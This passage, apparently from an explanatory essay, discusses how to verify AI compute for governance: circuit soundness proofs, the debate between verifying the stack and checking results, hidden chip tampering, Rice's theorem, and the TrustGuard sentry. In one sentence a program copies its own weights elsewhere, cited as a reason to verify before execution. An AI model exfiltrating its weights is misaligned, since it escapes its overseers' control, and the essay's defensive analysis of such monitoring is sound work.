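Only q = 1 and r = 3 satisfy both conditions. If the compiler leaves out the second condition, a dishonest developer can choose q = 0 and r = 7 and prove that the answer is 0. Tests with honest inputs would never reveal the omission. Ruling it out requires a proof that the circuit accepts only results that the model allows. This is semantic preservation applied to a circuit instead of machine code.

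### Verifying the stack or checking its results

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches deserves the most effort. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only software with a proof. The strongest argument for verifying the stack is that a proof covers inputs nobody has sampled and applies before the program runs. An inspector who learns from sampling that a program copied its weights elsewhere can't undo the copying. Donaghy and colleagues emphasize openness more, and publish their data, code and checkpoints so that anyone can audit them.

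Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building complex chips that rival states could both trust. Attackers can alter a chip's doping, the impurities that control how its transistors behave, in ways that even an electron microscope may not reveal. Checking results also makes it hard to cheat in secret, because one detected violation can be enough to expose the cheater. Yao and colleagues also prefer checking. They object that attestation transfers trust to a single vendor, and that fixing the order of every operation means giving up well-developed libraries. Open-1B shows that doing without those libraries is at least possible for a small model.

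Some doubts apply to formal guarantees in general. Wheeler described correctness proofs for compilers as difficult to apply even to simple languages, but this objection has weakened now that AI agents can write such proofs in weeks. A harder objection to answer is that nobody can state some important rules precisely enough to prove anything about them. A program can check whether a model is on an approved list, but Cankaya notes that deciding whether its outputs are evidence of a forbidden use takes judgement. Petrie and Aarne point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide every question about a program's behaviour from its code. They are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, and suggest logging the operations that actually run.

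Cankaya's design still relies on formal verification for its smallest parts, the instructors, because they are the only parts that must be trusted. The TrustGuard project suggests how small such a part can be. Its "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and holds back any output it can't confirm. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, well under half the size of seL4.
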